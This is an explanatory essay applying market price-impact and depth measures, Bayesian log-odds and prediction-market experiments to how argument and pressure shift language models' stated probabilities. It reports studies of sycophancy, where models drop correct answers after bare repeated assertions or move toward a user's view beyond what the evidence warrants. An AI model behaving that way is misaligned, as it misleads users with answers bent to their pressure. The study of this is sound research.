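# Measuring how far argument and pressure move a language model's stated probabilities

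## Stated probabilities and the ways a conversation can move them

A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can attach a probability to a claim. If a user asks whether a bridge opened before 1900, the model may reply that this is 70% likely. If the user then argues by presenting documents, saying they remember otherwise, or simply getting annoyed, the model may give a different number.

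Two models can both put the bridge claim at 70% and respond very differently to the same objection. One might go to 65% and stay near there through a long dispute, while the other drops to 20% at once. The original 70% doesn't predict which will happen. Financial markets have a similar problem, since two shares at the same price can react differently to the same sale, and economists have spent decades measuring how far a trade of a given size moves a price. Their tools might also measure how far argument and pressure move a model's probability. No one seems to have published such a measurement for a language model, so the evidence has to come from experiments that people ran for other reasons.

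The two models are invented, but there is some evidence that the probability a real model gives a claim does not determine how firmly it holds that probability. In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) tested 12 models on simple factual claims about cities, medicines and word meanings. They estimated each model's support for a claim from its internal activations. They also gave each claim a stability score, which is high if support holds up when the model considers the claim alongside other things it does not reject. Then they paired claims with nearly equal support but different scores, and challenged the model three times on each, as a user who disagrees might. Support for the less stable claim moved more, on average, in 30 of 36 combinations of model and subject. The differences were small, typically one to three percentage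 points per challenge, and the 95% interval for the difference was entirely above zero in only 11 of the 36. This evidence is modest, and it compares claims within a model rather than one model with another.

*Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026) put models through several turns of persuasion. In GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3-70B, the answers the models kept had started out with higher confidence than those they abandoned, as one would expect. The reverse was true of Qwen 2.5-7B, where the answers it kept had started at 2.85 on the study's confidence scale and those it eventually abandoned had started at 3.59 to 4.01.

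### Reading a probability from a model

A stated probability is the probability a model gives for a claim, in any form an experimenter can observe. The term implies nothing about an inner belief. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) similarly defines a stated belief as a response to a question, and warns that it may not match what the model represents internally. The paper's results give some reason for this caution, because stated beliefs and actions shifted by different amounts. When models debated moral dilemmas and safety questions with each other, GPT-5 showed a 54.7% shift in its stated beliefs and a 40.6% shift in the actions it chose, while Claude 4 Sonnet showed shifts of 24.9% and 40.0%, respectively.

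The most direct way to get a probability from a model is to ask it to state one. The model may answer with a number, such as "73%", or choose a phrase. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) offered models ten phrases, each assigned a range, such as 0.6 to 0.7 for "Likely" and 0.9 to 1.0 for "Almost certain". In *Pander Score*, Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026) instead inferred probabilities from ordinary prose by having other language models judge how much the writer of a given reply would pay for a bet worth $1 if the claim is true.

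The second method uses token probabilities. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. For a multiple-choice question, an experimenter can take the probabilities of A, B, C and D at the step where the answer is due and rescale them to add up to one. The third method, repeated sampling, is to ask the same question many times and count the answers. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) samples each question ten times, so seven "yes" answers would give a probability of 70%.

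These readings can disagree, and a single reading can vary. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) held each answer fixed and changed only the text before it, and the average token reading went from 0.149 to 0.732.

A measure of movement also has to follow the probability of a single claim, because a model can change its answer while reporting the same confidence. *Geometric Parrots* (2026), a study of models that reason about images, found that three identical assertions could argue a model out of a correct answer while its reported confidence hardly changed. The later figure was the model's confidence in its new answer. If a model is 90% sure of A, gives way, and is then 90% sure of B, the probability of A has fallen sharply. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, avoid this problem by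 tracking confidence in the option the model chose first, whatever it chooses later.

### The log-odds scale

Percentage points are a poor ruler for this movement. Going from 50% to 55% is a slight change of mind. Going from 95% to 99% is a large one, because the chance of being wrong falls from one in twenty to one in a hundred. Botas and colleagues use this comparison to explain why they work in log-odds. The odds of a claim with probability p are p/(1 − p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that:

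log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

A probability of 50% has log-odds of zero, and 70% has log-odds of 0.85. On this scale the step from 50% to 55% is 0.20 and the step from 95% to 99% is 1.65.

The scale suits evidence because of Bayes' rule, the theorem of probability that says how a new observation should change a probability. The rule needs one fact about the observation, its likelihood ratio: how probable the observation is if the claim is true, divided by how probable it is if the claim is false. In log-odds the rule is a sum:

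log-odds after = log-odds before + ln(likelihood ratio)

In the bridge example, the user reports that a city guidebook from 1900 does not mention the bridge. If such a guidebook would omit an existing bridge 30% of the time and a bridge that had not yet opened 90% of the time (a few guidebooks list planned works), then the omission is three times as likely when the claim is false as when it is true. Its likelihood ratio is one third, and the natural logarithm of one third is −1.10. The model started at log odds of 0.85, so it should end at −0.25, a probability of about 44%.

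The same guidebook would move a model from 95% to 86%, or from 99% to 97%. The effect shrinks from 26 to 9 to 2 in percentage points, but in log-odds it is 1.10 every time. Log-odds can therefore describe the size of a piece of evidence without reference to who received it. Good (1979), in *A. M. Turing's statistical work in World War II*, recalls that Alan Turing used these logarithms for codebreaking, and that the philosopher Charles Peirce had called the same quantity "weight of evidence" in 1878. Turing measured it in decibans, and the guidebook's effect is a little under five of them. Good thought a deciban or half a deciban was about the smallest change a person could feel.

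Pieces of evidence add up if they are independent. Arbital's *Bayes' rule* gives the example of five independent observations, each twice as likely if a claim is true as if it is false, which successively raise the claim's probability from 50% to 67%, 80%, 89%, 94% and 97%. In an argument, a second guidebook by a different author counts as further evidence, but a reprint of the first does not.

The rule also works in reverse. *odds technical explanation*, an article on the forum LessWrong, explains that a change in log-odds shows how strong the evidence would have to be to justify it. The model that fell from 70% to 20% lowered its log-odds by 2.23, which would be justified only by an objection about nine times more likely if the claim is false than if it is true.

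None of this assumes that language models follow Bayes' rule. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, use the rule as a standard for judging whether an update is warranted and say that it does not describe how models behave.

### Evidence, opinion and pressure

A user can give a model evidence about a claim, such as a guidebook, a measurement, a counterexample, or an error they spotted in the model's arithmetic. Each is evidence because it would turn up more often if the claim were true than if it were false, or the reverse. Much of what users write is not evidence in this sense.

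Often a message says only that somebody holds a view. "I think it opened in 1910" gives no reason, but it is some evidence, because people are somewhat more likely to think so if it's true. The strength of that evidence depends on how often the speaker is right, which is usually unknown. Kumaran and colleagues solved this by stating the speaker's accuracy. They asked a model to choose between two latitudes for a city, then told it that another language model, which was fictional, had picked the other one and had an accuracy of, for example, 70%. On a choice between two options, an adviser with 70% accuracy is right seven times for every three it is wrong, so its answer alone has a size of 0.85 (the natural log of 7/3). A model that starts at 70% and hears this adviser disagree should move to exactly 50%. An adviser with 60% accuracy should move it to 61%, and one with 50% accuracy is no better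 than chance and should leave it at 70%. These calculations assume that the model and the adviser make mistakes independently, which may not hold here because the researchers told the model that both had learned from the same dataset.

Someone's opinion is weak evidence, so moving toward it is not necessarily a fault. *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) bases its method on this point. Models seem to discount hearsay, but only a little. In *Hearsay or Fact?*, Jhang (2026) gave models a short scene and a hypothesis about it, then added a sentence either as something the model had "learned" or as something "someone said". The added sentences moved the stated probability in the right direction by 16 to 29 points on average, depending on the model and its set-up. In 13 of 15 set-ups, the "learned" wording moved it further than the "someone said" wording, by between 2.0 and 8.9 points.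 Jhang makes no claim about whether this discount is the right size, and nobody can tell from these data, because they record the direction in which a sentence should move the probability but not how far.

A user can also apply pressure without evidence by insisting, showing displeasure or repeating the point. Such a message is about as likely whether the claim is true or false, so its likelihood ratio is about one, and both the logarithm and the warranted movement are about zero. The first time a user says "it opened in 1910", the statement expresses an opinion. The third time, it adds almost nothing, yet this kind of repetition could cause the models in *Geometric Parrots* to lose correct answers. In real conversation, pressure and evidence are harder to separate. A civil engineer who keeps insisting may be showing how sure she is, and sure engineers are probably right more often than unsure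 ones.

Giving way to a user is usually called sycophancy, a term researchers use broadly. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) describes the broad sense as agreement with users even when that agreement is not warranted. Studies have applied the term to accepting false claims, supporting a user's conduct in a quarrel, supporting their politics, and failing to question how they framed a problem. For probabilities, sycophancy can be defined more narrowly as movement toward a user's view beyond what the information in that view warrants. Botas and colleagues use nearly the same definition and find that models differ widely. In conversation, the support that Claude Fable 5 expresses for a claim barely depends on the user's apparent stance, while the support expressed by GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, moves about 28% as far as that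 stance does, measured in log-odds.

The definition sensibly leaves out motive. Shapira and colleagues attached the same false claim to different sources and found that models followed an apparently credible outside source far more often than they followed the user. It made little difference whether the model expected the user or only a private grader to see its answer. This suggests that much of what looks like flattery is a tendency to give too much weight to whatever appears in the conversation.

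The same fall in probability can therefore be right in one conversation and wrong in another. After the guidebook, a fall from 70% to 44% is correct by Bayes' rule. After "No, you're wrong, check again", which gives no evidence, the same fall lowers the model's log-odds by 1.10 without justification. If an objection is nine times as likely when the claim is false as when it is true, the model should fall further, to about 21%. Botas and colleagues give the example of a patient who changes her mind after hearing a doctor's diagnosis, which no one would call sycophancy. Shapira and colleagues judge an update by the support available at the time rather than by whether the final answer is true, because good evidence sometimes points the wrong way and a baseless assertion is sometimes correct.

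Firmness alone is therefore a bad thing to reward, because a model can score well on resisting users by rarely adopting anyone's suggestions. In the same study, Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 78% of the time. When a credible source made the suggestion, Opus still adopted it only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet, even though the suggestion would have corrected the model's wrong first answer on half of the questions.

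### Why markets come in

To tell these cases apart, we need to measure how far the probability moved relative to the size of whatever moved it. Finance has long studied this kind of ratio. A price is the amount at which people currently buy and sell something, and an order is an instruction to buy or sell a certain quantity. Impact is the change in price that an order of a given size causes. Depth is the quantity needed to move the price by a given amount, which makes it the inverse of impact, as *Statistical theory of the continuous double auction* shows for the immediate effect of an order.

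In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay $1 if a claim turns out to be true, and a price of 70 cents is commonly read as a probability of 70%. Botas and colleagues use the same contract as the bet for interpreting a model's prose. If someone sells 500 contracts in each of two such markets, both priced at 70 cents, the price might slip to 69 cents in the first and fall to 55 in the second. The second market is shallow, but its price before the sale didn't show that, just as the 70% stated by the model that dropped to 20% didn't show how far it would move.

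Kyle (1985) built the classic model of why orders move prices. An insider knows something about what the asset is worth, other people trade for unrelated reasons, and the market makers who set the price cannot tell whose orders are whose. Any order might come from the insider, so every order moves the price. Kyle's lambda is the amount the price moves per unit of trading. Robin Hanson's logarithmic market maker, an automated trader for prediction markets, has a setting that fixes in advance the market's depth, which is how much trading it takes to move the price. A language model has an advantage over Kyle's market makers because it can read the whole message, and a message that offers information, such as a guidebook passage, usually looks different from one that only applies pressure, such as a complaint.

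## How markets measure price impact and depth

### Kyle's model

A market maker is a person or firm that stands ready to trade with anyone who wants to buy or sell. The simplest version of Kyle's model has one asset, one round of trading and three parties.

The asset has a true value, v, which will become public after trading ends. Until then, most people know only that v follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean p₀ and variance Σ₀. An insider knows v exactly and chooses a number of shares to buy, x, which is negative for a sale. The combined order of the noise traders, who trade for unrelated reasons such as needing cash, is u. It is also normal, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of σᵤ. The market maker sees the total order flow, y = x + u, but not its two parts, and sets the price to the expected value of the asset given that total:

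p = E[v | y]

Kyle then looks for a solution in which the price moves in proportion to the order flow:

p = p₀ + λy

An insider who buys x shares should expect to pay p₀ + λx for each, because the noise traders' orders average out to zero. The expected profit is therefore (v − p₀ − λx)x. Buying more shares raises this at first, but every extra share also makes all the others more expensive, and the profit peaks at

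x = (v − p₀) / 2λ

The market maker knows that the insider will do this sum, so the order flow is a signal of v with noise added. The best estimate of v from such a signal is a regression line, whose slope is the covariance of v and y divided by the variance of y. If β stands for 1/2λ, the number of shares the insider buys for each dollar by which the asset is underpriced, the slope is

λ = βΣ₀ / (β²Σ₀ + σᵤ²)

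Putting 1/2λ back in for β and solving gives Kyle's lambda:

λ = √Σ₀ / 2σᵤ

Depth is 1/λ, the order flow that moves the price by one dollar. It increases with noise trading and decreases with how much the insider might know. García del Molino, Mastromatteo and colleagues explain in *The Multivariate Kyle model* (2018) that more noise makes order flow a less reliable signal, so the price should stay closer to where it started.

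Suppose the share's expected value is $50 with a standard deviation of $2, and the noise traders' combined order has a standard deviation of 100 shares. Lambda is then 2/(2 × 100), or 0.01 dollars per share, and the depth is 100 shares per dollar. An insider who knows the share is worth $53 buys 150 shares. If the noise traders' orders cancel out, the price rises to $51.50 and the insider makes $225. If the share is worth exactly $50 on another day, the insider doesn't trade, but the price still rises to $51.50 if the noise traders buy 150 shares. The market maker saw the same order flow on both days and could not have known that a higher price was justified only on the first.

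In the first case, the price moves only halfway to the true value. The insider could have closed the gap by buying 300 shares, but that would have left no profit. In a presentation looking back on the model, Kyle (2023) describes the insider as trading half the quantity that would put all the information into the price. On average, the variance of the asset's value given the price is half what it was before trading, so the standard deviation in the example falls from $2 to $1.41. Doubling the noise doubles the depth, but the insider responds by trading twice as much, so the variance after trading stays the same.

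For traders, impact is a cost. But in this model it is also the only way for information to reach the price, and there is a right amount of it. Suppose the insider keeps buying 50 shares for each dollar of underpricing, as in the example. If the market maker ignored orders altogether and left the price at $50, it would typically miss the true value by $2. With a lambda of 0.01 the typical miss is $1.41. With a lambda of 0.02, the insider's information would reach the price in full, but the noise would move the price twice as far as before, and the typical miss would be $2 again. Reacting twice as strongly as one should is exactly as bad as not reacting at all. (In practice the insider would adapt. Against a price that never moved, they would buy as many shares as they could.)

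Kyle also let the insider trade many times before the value becomes public. The insider then trades on the information gradually. As the rounds get closer together, the depth becomes constant over time, and the price reflects all the insider's information by the end of trading.

### Tightness, depth and resilience

Depth is only one part of liquidity, and Kyle names two others, tightness and resiliency. Tightness is the cost of buying and then quickly selling again. Resiliency is the speed at which the price recovers from a random shock that carried no information. Kyle takes from the economist Fischer Black the idea that a good market is almost perfectly tight and resilient enough for prices to return to the underlying value, but not infinitely deep.

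The standard account of tightness is a model that Lawrence Glosten and Paul Milgrom published in the same year as Kyle's. As Aldridge (2026) summarises it in *Liquidity Premium and Investment Horizons*, a dealer who expects no profit quotes different prices for buying and selling only because some customers are better informed. Suppose an asset is equally likely to be worth $1 or nothing. A fifth of customers know which, and the others buy or sell at random. The next customer will be a buyer 60% of the time if the asset is worth $1 and 40% of the time if it is worthless, so the dealer should sell at 60 cents and buy at 40 cents. These prices follow from Bayes' rule, with each purchase having a likelihood ratio of 1.5 in favour of the asset being worth $1.

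Economists don't observe Σ₀ or σᵤ in real markets, so they usually estimate lambda by regressing price changes on order flow. Aldridge estimated one slope per firm per month for 9,893 US firms between 2020 and 2025. The median slope was about $1 per million shares, the 5th percentile was 3 cents, and the 95th was $38, so depth varied more than a thousandfold.

These figures, however, come from daily data that do not show whether buyers or sellers started the trades, so Aldridge counts a day's whole volume as buying if the price rose and as selling if it fell. The estimated slope must then be positive, even in a market where orders have no effect on prices. Measuring impact properly requires a measure of buying and selling pressure that doesn't depend on the price change.

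### A market maker with a depth setting

A small prediction market may have nobody willing to act as market maker, so Hanson's logarithmic market maker uses a formula that always quotes a price. *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (Hanson, 2007) describes it as a cross between a betting market, which gets good estimates from groups, and a scoring rule, which gets them from individuals by paying for accuracy. *Combinatorial Information Market Design* (Hanson, 2003) explains that it works as an automated market maker when there are many traders and as a plain scoring rule when there are very few.

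For a yes-or-no claim that starts at 50%, let q be the number of "yes" shares the formula has sold minus the number of "no" shares. Each share pays $1 if it turns out to be right. The price p of a "yes" share then satisfies

ln(p / (1 − p)) = q / b

The left side is the log-odds of the price. Buying one "yes" share raises the log-odds by 1/b, whatever the price was before, just as a piece of evidence shifts the log-odds of a probability by the same amount whatever the starting probability. The constant b is the market's depth on this scale.

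Suppose b is 100 and a trader thinks the claim is 70% likely. The log-odds of 70% are 0.847, so moving the price from 0.50 to 0.70 takes 84.7 shares. The trader pays a rising price for them, and the total cost of pushing a price up from p₀ to p₁ is

b × ln((1 − p₀) / (1 − p₁))

which here is 100 × ln(0.5/0.3), or $51.08. If the claim is true, the shares pay $84.73 and the trader gains $33.65. If it is false, the trader loses the $51.08. A trader who cares only about the average result will stop at 0.70, because the next share would cost more than they think it is worth.

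If b is 1,000, the same move takes 847 shares and costs $510.80, ten times as much. A trader with $51 could move this deeper market only from 50% to 52.5%. The extra depth protects the price from a misinformed trader, but it also limits how far an informed trader can correct it. Depth also increases the most that the person funding the market can lose, which is b × ln 2, or $69 when b is 100 and $693 when it is 1,000.

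Because the scale is log-odds, moving the price by one percentage point costs more near the extremes. With b at 100, moving it from 50% to 55% costs $10.54, while moving it from 95% to 99% costs $160.94.

On the large prediction markets, people rather than a formula supply most of the quotes, so depth depends on the current offers, which anyone can look up. The blog post *Judge prediction markets by depth, not volume* (iter.ca) recommends asking how much it would cost to move the price by two percentage points. (In Hanson's market with b at 100, this costs $4.08 when the price starts at 50%.) According to the post, this is a better measure than total trading volume because a market that was busy months ago may be thin today, though depth can also vanish, as people can withdraw their offers at any time.

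### The square-root law

In Kyle's model an order twice as large moves the price twice as far. In real markets it usually doesn't. Large investors split their orders into many small ones and execute them over hours or days, and researchers call the whole series a metaorder. Its average effect on the price follows a formula known as the square-root law:

impact = Y × σ × √(Q / V)

Here Q is the size of the metaorder, V is the market's total daily volume, σ is the typical daily price movement, and Y is a constant close to one. If Y is one and the price typically moves 2% a day, an investor who buys 1% of the daily volume pushes the price up by 0.2%. Buying four times as much pushes it up by only 0.4%.

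The speed at which a metaorder is executed seems to have surprisingly little effect on its price impact. In *On Bonart's interpretation of the Square-Root Impact Law*, Bouchaud, Mastromatteo and Tóth (2026) give the example of two metaorders of equal size, one making up 0.1% of trading during its execution and the other 1%. The first takes ten times as long, but both have essentially the same impact.

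The best evidence on how price impact grows with order size comes from Japan. *Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?* (Sato and Kanazawa, 2024) uses records of every order on the Tokyo Stock Exchange from January 2012 to November 2019, with labels that let the researchers follow individual trading desks. They treated successive market orders in the same direction from the same desk as one metaorder. For each heavily traded stock, they then estimated the power of metaorder size that best fitted the impact. A power of 1 would mean that impact is proportional to size, and a power of 0.5 would mean that it grows with the square root of size. Over 2,299 estimates (stocks in both halves of the period count twice), the average was 0.489 with a standard deviation of 0.071.

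To test whether this spread reflected real differences between stocks, the researchers simulated prices that followed an exact square root and ran the same estimation on them. The simulated average was also 0.489, and the spread was 0.062, nearly as wide as the real one. So the small shortfall from 0.5 probably comes from the estimation method, and there is little sign that stocks differ. The average for the 1,293 most active desks was similar, at 0.493. Under two established theories, the power should vary from stock to stock with the distribution of order sizes, but the researchers found no such relationship in the data.

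*Empirical Confirmation of the Square-Root Law of Market Impact* (Vasaikar, 2026) found the same result in a much smaller American test. Over 178 days of trading in Apple shares, a square root fitted clearly better than a straight line. However, the trading records were anonymous, so Vasaikar had to guess which orders belonged together.

Some researchers accept the curve but doubt that trading causes it. Jean-Philippe Bouchaud, who heads research at the hedge fund Capital Fund Management, explains their argument in *What the Tokyo data cornucopia reveals about market impact*. The typical distance a price moves grows with the square root of time. If investors buy in proportion to how far ahead they can predict the price, it will rise with the square root of the amount they bought, even if their buying has no effect on it. Bouchaud thinks the Tokyo study refutes this, because the law held for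 every kind of trader, informed or not. His reading is reasonable, but the data identify only trading desks, so they don't show which traders were informed.

The law has no agreed explanation. Bouchaud long favoured the idea that a rising price draws in more and more sellers, which slows the rise. This theory predicts that small orders should have impact proportional to their size and that only larger ones should follow the square-root law. By Bouchaud's own account, the switch happens at sizes a hundred to a thousand times smaller than the theory predicts.

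In *Diffusive in plain sight* (2026), Bonart proposes instead that the law follows from the unpredictability of prices. Traders who spot a pattern in prices trade on it until it disappears, so one investor's effect on the price must look like a random walk, whose typical distance from its start grows with the square root of the number of steps. Bouchaud and colleagues object that this gives the typical size of the movement, not its average, which is zero for an ordinary random walk. For the average to follow a square root, each trade in a metaorder has to move the price less than the one before. Traders would then have to detect when each metaorder began, which Bouchaud and colleagues consider implausible when orders are anonymous.

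Kyle's lambda applies to everyone's orders added together, so the square-root law for single metaorders does not quite contradict it. *The Subtle Interplay between Square-root Impact, Order Imbalance & Volatility* (2025) sets out to reconcile that law with a roughly linear relationship between average price changes and the total imbalance of orders. The square-root law does mean that one number cannot describe how a market responds to a single trader. In the example above, the investor who bought 1% of the daily volume moved the price by 0.2% for each percent bought, and the investor who bought 4% moved it by 0.1% for each percent, so an estimate of depth from small orders would be too low for large ones.

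### Temporary and permanent impact

After a metaorder ends, the price usually drifts part of the way back. Economists call the part that disappears temporary impact and the part that remains permanent impact. In a second column, *Markets never forget*, Bouchaud writes that the decay takes days or weeks and is only partial. He cites an estimate by the economists Xavier Gabaix and Ralph Koijen that buying $1 of US shares, without any special information, raises the total value of the market by about $5 over several months. But in the 2026 paper, Bouchaud, Mastromatteo and Tóth refer to an "observed decay toward zero", so the size of the permanent part is unclear even within one research group's writing.

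To explain how orders with no information behind them could have lasting effects, Bouchaud borrows Black's idea that nobody knows the true value of a share very precisely, so investors treat the current price as a clue to what others think. When somebody pushes the price up, other investors raise their own estimates a little, and the new price begins to look justified.

Gur Huberman and Werner Stanzl proved in 2004 that if the rule for price impact stays the same over time, permanent impact has to be proportional to order size. Under any other rule, a trader could make money by buying and selling the same shares (a round trip) without knowing anything about them.

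To see why, suppose that an order for n shares permanently moves the price by √n dollars, and that the trader trades at the price after the move. Starting from $100, the trader buys nine shares one at a time at $101, $102 and so on up to $109, for a total of $945. Then they sell all nine in a single order. The price falls by √9, or $3, to $106, and the trader receives $954. They have made $9, hold no shares, and can do it again starting from $106. If impact were $1 per share for orders of any size, the final sale would have taken the price back to $100 and the trader would have lost $45. A pricing rule that allowed this kind of profit would not last long, because traders would repeat the trade until the market makers ran out of money or changed the rule.

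The square-root law is compatible with this argument for two reasons. First, some of the impact it describes is temporary. Second, the law applies to the metaorder as a whole, and Bouchaud and colleagues report that how traders split it hardly matters, so splitting an order doesn't increase its impact as it does in the example. Bouchaud's theory combines a short-term square-root impact with a permanent impact that is proportional to size, as Huberman and Stanzl require.

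Hanson's market maker passes the test too. Its price depends only on how many shares are outstanding, so a trader who buys 84.7 shares for $51.08 and immediately sells them back gets $51.08, and the price returns to 50%. The formula doesn't make price changes fade over time, so any recovery has to come from other traders.

### Pushing prediction markets at random

It is hard to tell from ordinary market data how much other traders reverse a price change, because some orders carry information and the price should stay where those orders move it. Rasooly and Rozzi (2025) avoided this problem in *How manipulable are prediction markets?* by placing bets at random, so the bets could not carry any information.

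The researchers used Manifold, a site with about 10,000 active users, where people bet with a play currency that they could convert into donations to charity. Between December 2023 and April 2024, they picked 817 markets on subjects such as elections, wars and the Oscars, and randomly assigned each to one of three groups. They bought "yes" shares in the first group until the price rose by five percentage points, bought "no" shares in the second until it fell by five points, and left the third alone. They then recorded the prices every hour for 30 days, and once more after 60 days.

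The bets opened a gap of ten points between the average "yes" market and the average "no" market. If the markets had been fully resilient, the gap would have closed completely. It was still 7.5 points after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after 60 days. The gap therefore closed more slowly after the first week, and more than half of it remained after two months. The 60-day figure has a standard error of 1.4 points, so it is far from zero but not very precise.

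Markets with at least the median number of traders undid 33% of the push within a week, compared with 17% for the rest. Markets undid 47% if the forecasting site Metaculus had a probability for the same question, and 23% if it didn't. Markets with more trading in the previous day also recovered more, and only this difference was statistically significant at the 5% level. The researchers did not assign these characteristics at random, so busy markets may differ from quiet ones in other ways that affect recovery.

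The pattern fits a simulation that Rasooly and Rozzi had built. In its basic version, 11 traders with different opinions bet against a push in the price from 50% to 55% and reverse about 40% of it. They don't reverse more because they dislike risk and have limited money. The more the traders revise their opinions toward the market price, as in Bouchaud's explanation of permanent impact, the more of the push remains. If they adopt the price as their own opinion, all of it remains. An outside source such as Metaculus gives people a reason not to follow the price.

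People might not bother to correct prices when they are playing for charity, so the researchers repeated the experiment in 110 Manifold markets that used a currency convertible into dollars, pushing prices by four points. The gap again shrank but did not close over the six days for which they had complete data. Recovery looked faster than in the main experiment, but the sample was too small to be sure, and these markets were also busier.

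Other markets have proved more resilient. Rasooly and Rozzi cite an experiment by Colin Camerer, who placed large bets on horses at racetracks and cancelled them around 12 minutes later. The effect on the odds disappeared within about 20 minutes. Bettors at a racetrack see similar races every day and may largely agree on what the odds should be, whereas few people have a firm view of their own on most of Manifold's questions.

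The Manifold markets were also very shallow. Rasooly and Rozzi excluded any that would have cost more than 200 units of the play currency ($2 at the exchange rate of the time) to move by five points. It is unclear whether deeper markets would recover better. Rasooly and Rozzi suspect that a push of the same size might last longer in them, because it would cost more to undo and an expensive bet looks better informed. They also used only one size of push in each experiment, and think much larger ones might fade faster because other traders would not believe the new price.

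## Treating an argument as an order: what carries over and what does not

Rasooly and Rozzi could measure how Manifold's markets responded because they knew how much they had bought and could read the price every hour. A similar experiment on a language model needs a counterpart for each of these quantities.

| Market | Conversation | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Price | Log-odds of the claim, from the model's stated probability | Different ways of reading the probability can disagree |
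| Order | A message that argues for or against the claim | One message can bear on many claims |
| Order size | The evidence in the message, or the effort behind it | Shares come in units and arguments don't |
| Noise trading | Pressure without evidence | A model can often see that a message contains no evidence |
| Price impact | Shift in log-odds per unit of argument or pressure | The number depends on the unit |
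| Depth | Argument or pressure needed to shift the log-odds by one | The same |
| Spread | Variation between repeated answers to one question | A market's spread has a different cause |
| Resilience | Return of the probability after the pressure stops | No other traders push it back |

The noise-trading row carries over only in part. In Kyle's model, more noise makes the market deeper, because each share traded is then weaker evidence about the asset. But a good language model shouldn't become harder to move with every kind of evidence just because a user is noisy. If a user has insisted five times that the bridge opened in 1910, the model has reason to discount the sixth assertion, but not a scanned page from the 1900 guidebook (unless it suspects a forgery), because the page is equally good evidence however often the user has repeated the claim.

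The spread row is the weakest match. The dealer in the Glosten–Milgrom example buys at 40 cents and sells at 60 because the dealer will put the probability at 40% after a customer sells and 60% after a customer buys. The closest equivalent in a conversation is the gap between a model's probability after one user says the claim is false and its probability after another says it's true, but that gap already measures impact. Variation between repeated answers comes mostly from the random choice of words, but it matters because nobody can detect a shift smaller than this variation from a single conversation.

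### The second dimension of a probability

In 1921, John Maynard Keynes wrote in "The Weight of Arguments", a chapter of his *Treatise on Probability*, that new evidence can raise or lower a probability but always adds to the "weight" of the argument, meaning roughly the amount of relevant knowledge behind it. Someone who has read one guidebook and someone who has read forty may both put the bridge claim at 70%, but the second person's 70% has more weight. Keynes said he was unsure how much this mattered. "Always" may be too strong, since a discovery can show people that they knew less than they thought.

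Keynes's weight differs from the "weight of evidence" that Peirce described and Turing used. Theirs is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio, so it can be negative, and two pieces of evidence can cancel out. Such a pair leaves the probability unchanged but still adds to Keynes's weight.

In *Resiliency, propensities, and causal necessity*, Skyrms (1977) proposed a related concept, resiliency, which is the degree to which a probability resists change when new information arrives. Traders would call this depth, and they use "resiliency" for a price's recovery after a shock. A model that drops from 70% to 20% after an insult and is back at 70% two messages later therefore has little resiliency in Skyrms's sense and a lot in the market's. In a 2026 thesis, Donskov argues that people whose probabilities are not resilient in Skyrms's sense should expect new evidence to be valuable. This would explain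 why two people with the same probabilities and goals can reasonably disagree about whether to keep investigating.

A single probability does not show how firmly a forecaster holds it. One proposal on the forum LessWrong was to show this by stating a forecast as a list of bets, for example $50 at 45%, $1,000 at 20% and $10,000 at 10% on a candidate winning an election. This forecaster would risk a little money at a price close to their best guess, but would want much better odds before risking a lot. A more ambitious view, also from LessWrong, is that an order book (the prices and quantities at which people are offering to trade) represents a belief better than one probability does, because it shows how the price would change as somebody bought more.

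But the amounts also depend on how rich the forecaster is, how much they dislike risk and who might take the bet. The blog post *Probability, uncertainty, and markets* discusses the last factor. If you offer to bet on whether aliens exist, the people who accept will tend to know more than you do, so you should leave a wide margin on either side of your probability even if you are sure it is well calibrated. A small offer could therefore reflect weak evidence, limited wealth or a well-informed opponent. Wealth can't distort a language model's answers, because the model has no money.

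*Evidence Markets* (Hossain, Andrade and colleagues, 2026) proposes a version of Hanson's market in which traders can submit evidence as well as bets, and the setting b falls as the quality of the evidence improves. The market therefore becomes shallower as it accumulates knowledge, the opposite of what Keynes's weight would suggest. The designers chose this rule to give traders a reason to report their beliefs honestly and submit all their evidence. Their b is part of a payment scheme and doesn't describe how firmly anyone should hold a belief.

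### Two coins

Suppose someone knows nothing about the bias of one coin, and has seen another land heads 499 times and tails 499 times. For either coin, they think the next toss has a 50% chance of landing heads.

Statisticians describe such states of knowledge with a beta distribution, written Beta(a, b), which spreads probability over the possible biases of the coin. The probability of heads on the next toss is a/(a + b). Each head adds one to a, and each tail adds one to b. The unknown coin is Beta(1,1), which treats every bias as equally likely, and the familiar coin is Beta(500,500).

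Now each coin lands heads once. The distribution for the unknown coin becomes Beta(2,1), and its probability of heads on the next toss rises to 2/3, or 0.667. The distribution for the familiar coin becomes Beta(501,500), and its probability rises to 0.5005. The familiar coin would need 500 heads in a row to reach 0.667. In log-odds, the estimate for the unknown coin moved by 0.693 and the estimate for the familiar coin by 0.002, so the familiar coin's estimate looks about 350 times as deep.

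But the head was stronger evidence for the unknown coin than for the familiar one. The claim is that the next toss will land heads, so the likelihood ratio is the probability of the head just seen if the next toss is also heads, divided by its probability if the next toss is tails. For the unknown coin, two heads in a row have a probability of 1/3, and a head followed by a tail has a probability of 1/6. Before the first head was seen, the next toss was equally likely to be heads or tails, so the likelihood ratio is 1/3 divided by 1/6, which is 2. For the familiar coin, the same calculation gives 501/500, or 1.002. The natural logarithms of 2 and 1.002 are 0.693 and 0.002, which are the distances the two estimates moved.

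This has to be so, because under Bayes' rule the shift in log-odds is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. For any ideal reasoner, any claim and any starting point,

shift in log-odds / ln(likelihood ratio) = 1

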